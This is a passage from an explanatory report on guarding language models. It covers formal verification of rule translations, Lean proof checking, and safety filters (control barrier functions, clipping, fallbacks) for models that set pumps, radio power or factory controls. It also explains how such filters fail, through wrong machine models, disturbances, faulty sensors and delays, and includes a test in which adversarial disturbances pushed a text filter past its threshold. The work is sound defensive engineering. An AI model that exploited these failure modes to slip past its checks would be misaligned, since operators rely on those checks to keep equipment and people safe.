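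By contrast, small language models were poor judges of translations. On a harder test, the best of three accepted 98.8% of correct translations but also half of the wrong ones.

Staff can test rules on concrete cases more easily than they can read logic. For example, they can decide whether a customer who returns an opened lamp after 12 days should get a refund, then compare their answer with the solver's. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends starting with such scenarios, which AWS's software generates from the rules. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. Its numerical check flagged 41 formal statements that a dataset had labelled correct, and experts found a defect in every one, either in the translation or in the original text.

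People still have to settle the doubtful cases. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that language models can detect most errors in formal statements but also raise many false alarms.

Developers can also avoid much of the translation by making the model answer in fixed fields. In *LLM Logic Guardrails*, a model recommends investments as a list of percentages, and rules check that they add up to 100 and that clients over 65 have at most 30% in risky assets. The rules also take the client's age from the model's output, but it should come from trusted state.

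### Why proof checking works better in mathematics

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, even if the language model that wrote the proof hallucinates constantly. Mathematicians don't have to read the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but they do have to read the statement and its definitions to make sure that they express the intended theorem. If they review these carefully, a proof that the kernel accepts is nearly certain to be right. The kernel can then check any number of attempted proofs of the same statement without another translation.

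A shop's chatbot makes new claims in every conversation, so there is no fixed statement that experts could review once. The shop's definitions are also incomplete, unlike the mathematical definition of a prime number. For example, the shop may not have decided whether a torn box with an intact inner seal counts as opened. And no proof can establish whether a particular box is open, because that is a fact about the world.

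Software verification has some of the same problems, because a program has an exact meaning but runs in an environment that people describe in ordinary language. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) uses language models to translate programs and their documentation for a verifier. It warns against treating the result as a complete proof about the original program, because the environment is described informally.

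Suppose 1% of the shop's verdicts use a wrong rule, 4% use a mistranslated answer and 2% use a false fact. Then up to 7% of verdicts rest on a mistake, even though the solver never makes one. A faster or more powerful solver would not lower that figure, though the shop might lower it by asking the customer whether the box is open.

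## Language models inside control loops

When a language model helps to run a pump, a factory line or a vehicle, its guardrails have to account for the fact that each command continues to have effects after the software sends it, and that whether a command is safe depends on the commands before and after it. A refund, by contrast, has had its full effect once the shop pays it, so a rule engine can check each refund separately.

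### Why a fixed range is not enough

Suppose a tank holds at most 1,000 litres, and a language model can set the pump that fills it to any flow from 0 to 20 litres a second. The pump slows down gradually, so if it is running at 20 litres a second when the model tells it to stop, another 100 litres flow in. The model commands 20 litres a second until the tank contains 950 litres, and then commands 0. The tank overflows by 50 litres, even though every command was within the range and the tank was below its limit when the model told the pump to stop. A narrower range would only delay the overflow, because even a slow pump overfills the tank if it runs for long enough.

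The car that drove towards a wall in the earlier example had the same problem. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes it as the fundamental problem in safety-critical control.

Clipping works for some physical limits. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) enforced several limits on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The force on the pilot closely follows the latest command, so clipping the command to between 0.2 and 4 times normal gravity was enough. Because the aircraft's controls lag slightly, the measured force went outside this range, but only by fractions of normal gravity. Altitude depends on the combined effect of many commands, so it needed a different method.

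### A safety filter for the tank

ReGuard, the safety filter described earlier, learned by trial and error to predict whether an action would still leave a way to stay safe. Classical safety filters calculate this from equations for how the machine moves.

One common method uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is zero or positive when the machine is in a safe state and negative when it is not. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, prove that a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one if its commands always satisfy

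rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The machine can approach its limit quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. Their full theorem also allows other increasing functions in place of α × h.

For the tank, the filter has to count the water that is already on its way:

- **State.** The committed volume, c, is the water in the tank plus the water that would still flow in if the pump received a stop command now. This is 5 litres for every litre per second of current flow. A command of u litres per second raises c by u litres each second.
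- **Limit.** The committed volume must not exceed 1,000 litres, so h = 1,000 − c.
- **Inequality.** With α = 0.1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.1 × (1,000 − c).
- **Corrected command.** The filter sends the permitted command closest to the model's proposal, which is the smaller of u and 0.1 × (1,000 − c).

If the model keeps asking for 20 litres a second, the filter does the following:

| Committed volume (litres) | Highest permitted command | Command sent |
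|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 20 |
| 800 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 | 10 | 10 |
| 980 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the pump at full flow, the filter starts to slow it when the tank contains 700 litres. The volume then approaches 1,000 litres but never exceeds it, whatever the model proposes.

Finding a suitable formula for an aircraft is much harder. Singletary and colleagues instead had software continually simulate a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the jet's current position. The closer the simulated turn came to breaking a limit, the more the software blended the turn into the human pilot's commands. In five flights in September 2024, the system passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This is good evidence that safety filters can work on real machines, but the tests did not involve a language model.

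### Why a bounded error keeps the system near its target

The filter prevents an overflow, but it does not keep the tank at the level its operators want. In their survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan describe how a system could stay near its target even if a model hallucinates. The model only adjusts settings, such as a target level, every few seconds or minutes. A fast conventional controller does the rest. The argument has four steps:

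1. The model's setting equals the ideal setting plus an error, and the error has a known maximum size.
2. The controller's commands change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the setting, so the error in the commands also has a maximum size.
3. The controller and the machine together are input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance can push them only a bounded distance off course.
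4. The system therefore ends up within a fixed distance of its target and stays there.

Suppose a second tank has a fast pump and a drain, and its controller changes the volume by 0.1 × (target − volume) litres each second. The ideal target is 600 litres, and the model's target is wrong by at most 50. The controller's commands are then wrong by at most 5 litres a second, and after t seconds

distance from 600 ≤ starting distance × e^(−0.1t) + 50.

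If the tank starts with 200 litres, the first term falls from 400 litres to about 1 litre within a minute. The volume is then at most 51 litres from the ideal.

The software can guarantee that the tank settles within 50 litres of the ideal 600 by clipping every target from the model to between 550 and 650 litres. If the model hallucinates a target of 6,000 litres, the controller receives 650 and the tank settles there. This guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy and would hold even if the targets were random. But if the permitted range is 300 to 900 litres, the tank can settle 300 litres from the ideal and still count as stable.

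Du and Chan make a weaker assumption, that the error stays within its maximum with a certain probability. If that probability is 99% and the software calls the model once a minute, the error will exceed the maximum on about 14 calls a day. Conformal calibration could help estimate the probability, but only for inputs similar to the calibration cases.

They call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", and acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably bound the error of a language model's output. Clipping bounds the error when the output is a single number, but not when it is a choice between operating modes, because opening the wrong valve is not a small deviation from opening the right one. If the model can also change how strongly the controller reacts, a bad setting may make the controller unstable, and the third step of the argument then fails.

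### Four designs and what they measured

Four designs from 2026 give the model different kinds of control. None of them reports results from real hardware.

| Use | What the model sets | What checks it | Main result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio power | Channel priorities and the power budget | Clipping and projection | 60% smaller gap between channels | 8 simulated channels |
| Roll-to-roll manufacturing | The controller's parameters | A simulation of each change | Tension error 56% and 82% lower in two tests | A simulated production line |
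| Fault recovery | Operating modes or targets | Symbolic rules, a simulation or both | None reported | Two simulated plants, offered for testing |
| Text generation | The text, as usual | A barrier filter on internal activity | Median distance from the toxicity threshold of 0.340 instead of 0.080 | A simulated two-token model |

In Wadayama's *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model takes a written policy, such as "Maximize total throughput", and sets priorities for a radio transmitter's channels. A conventional optimizer then divides the power among them. If the channels' power adds up to 50 units and the budget is 40, a projection step multiplies each channel's power by 0.8 to fit the budget. The software also caps the budget at the transmitter's maximum power, so the model cannot cause the transmitter to exceed it.

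In the main test, the policy was to equalize the information each channel carried, and halfway through, the strong channels became weak and vice versa. At the end, the gap between the best and worst channels was 0.22 bits with the model and 0.55 bits without it. But the optimizer without the model gave every channel equal priority, which maximizes total information instead of equalizing it across channels. The test therefore shows that the model can follow a policy, but not that it does better than a simple rule would. The guarantee covers only power, so the model would break no limit if an operator asked it to shut down the three weakest channels and it shut down the three strongest instead.

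**Roll-to-roll manufacturing.** Flexible electronics factories pass long sheets of material over rollers, and uneven tension causes wrinkles and damage. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes changes to the tension controller. In simulation, each change must stay within the motors' limits, improve performance and still work if the material or machine differs somewhat from the simulated one. Two rounds of changes cut the typical tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard predictive controller. When the line sped up tenfold, three rounds cut the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for the predictive controller.

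The "real" production line was a second simulation with different parameters, although the abstract describes a "lab-scale" system. Li and colleagues list hardware tests as future work. The experiment is still useful because it shows how misleading a simulation can be. The initial controller had an error of 0.38 newtons in the simulation used to design it and 2.36 newtons, about six times as much, on the simulated production line.

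**Fault recovery.** *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose how a chemical plant should recover from a fault. If a pump fails, the model might propose routing liquid through a bypass. A symbolic validator can check, with little computation, that the bypass exists and that the plant can switch to it from its current state.

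Such a check cannot show whether a reactor will reach a proposed temperature. If deposits have reduced the cooling system's capacity and its valve is already fully open, the reactor cannot reach a lower target, even though the number is valid. A simulation would reveal this, and the model could instead propose reducing the flow into the reactor. Because simulations are slow, Vyas and colleagues advise allowing only a few attempts and telling the model exactly which limit it broke and by how much. When the attempts run out, a conventional safety system takes over. Vyas and colleagues provide software for testing these ideas but report no performance figures.

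**Text generation.** *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as the system to be controlled, with its layers as moments in time and its activations as a moving point. A classifier scores how toxic the output is becoming, and h is the distance between that score and a threshold. The filter adjusts the numbers that represent the first token to keep h above 0.1, whereas an earlier barrier filter only kept it above zero.

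In 150 runs without disturbances, neither filter let the score cross the threshold, but 1.3% of the new filter's runs came within the 0.1 margin. With a deliberately harmful disturbance, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of the new filter's runs and 55% of the older filter's. With a disturbance twice as large, the rates were 65% and 78%. The new filter also intervened about 56 times as strongly.

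Singh and colleagues make no claims about commercial models, and the test model processed only two tokens. Using the method against hallucination would also require a score that reliably measures whether text is true. Without one, the filter would only keep the text away from whatever the classifier scores as false.

Language models already control some real equipment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a model that writes and runs experiments on trapped ions. A filter checks every call against hardware limits, such as a cap on radio power. This protects against dangerous settings, but the filter does not check whether the sequence of steps makes sense, so a badly designed experiment can still run.

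### How the guarantees fail

A filter can fail when its model of the machine is wrong. The tank's filter assumes that 100 litres flow in after a stop command at full flow. If the pump has worn and 200 litres flow in, the filter slows the pump too late, and the tank overflows by about 36 litres.

Outside disturbances have a similar effect. If rain adds 2 litres a second to a tank with no drain, the tank overflows even if the filter stops the pump. When the filter can act against a disturbance, the guarantee weakens gradually as the disturbance grows. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows that the machine then stays within a different region, whose boundary depends on the size of the disturbance. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) explains that larger disturbances move this boundary further outside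 the intended limits. Designers can compensate by setting a stricter limit if they know how large the disturbances can get.

If the level sensor reads 50 litres too low, the filter allows 1,050 litres. If the sensor is stuck at 600 litres, the filter approves full flow indefinitely. In both cases the filter calculates correctly from a wrong reading, so a second, independent sensor would help more than a better language model.

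If staff switch on the filter when the tank already contains 950 litres and the pump is at full flow, the committed volume is 1,050 litres. The inequality then requires a command of −5 litres a second, which a pump that only fills the tank cannot carry out, so this state is outside the certified region. Singh and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only starting points far enough from the threshold, and only while changing the first token can still affect the score.

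**Delay.** The tank's filter must update its command at least every 10 seconds. If it updates every 15 seconds, it may approve 20 litres a second at a committed volume of 800 litres, and another 300 litres will flow in before it can react. Singh and colleagues suggest that gaps between updates may also explain why some of their runs came too close to the threshold. The language model can be much slower than the filter, because the filter keeps correcting the model's last command while the model works on the next one. But the model's new proposal may be based on an old reading. If the model takes 30 seconds to respond, up to 600 litres may have flowed into the tank since that reading.

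**A missing fallback.** The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a safety filter needs, including up-to-date measurements, corrections the machine can carry out, and a fallback for failed calculations. The right fallback depends on what the model sets. Wadayama's optimizer keeps the last valid priorities when a call fails, which is reasonable because the optimizer still enforces the power limit. Keeping the last pump command could flood the tank if the filter has failed too. A mechanical float switch that cuts the pump's power at 900 litres would prevent this even if the model, the filter and the electronic sensor all failed, but the owner could no longer rely on filling the tank's last 100 litres.
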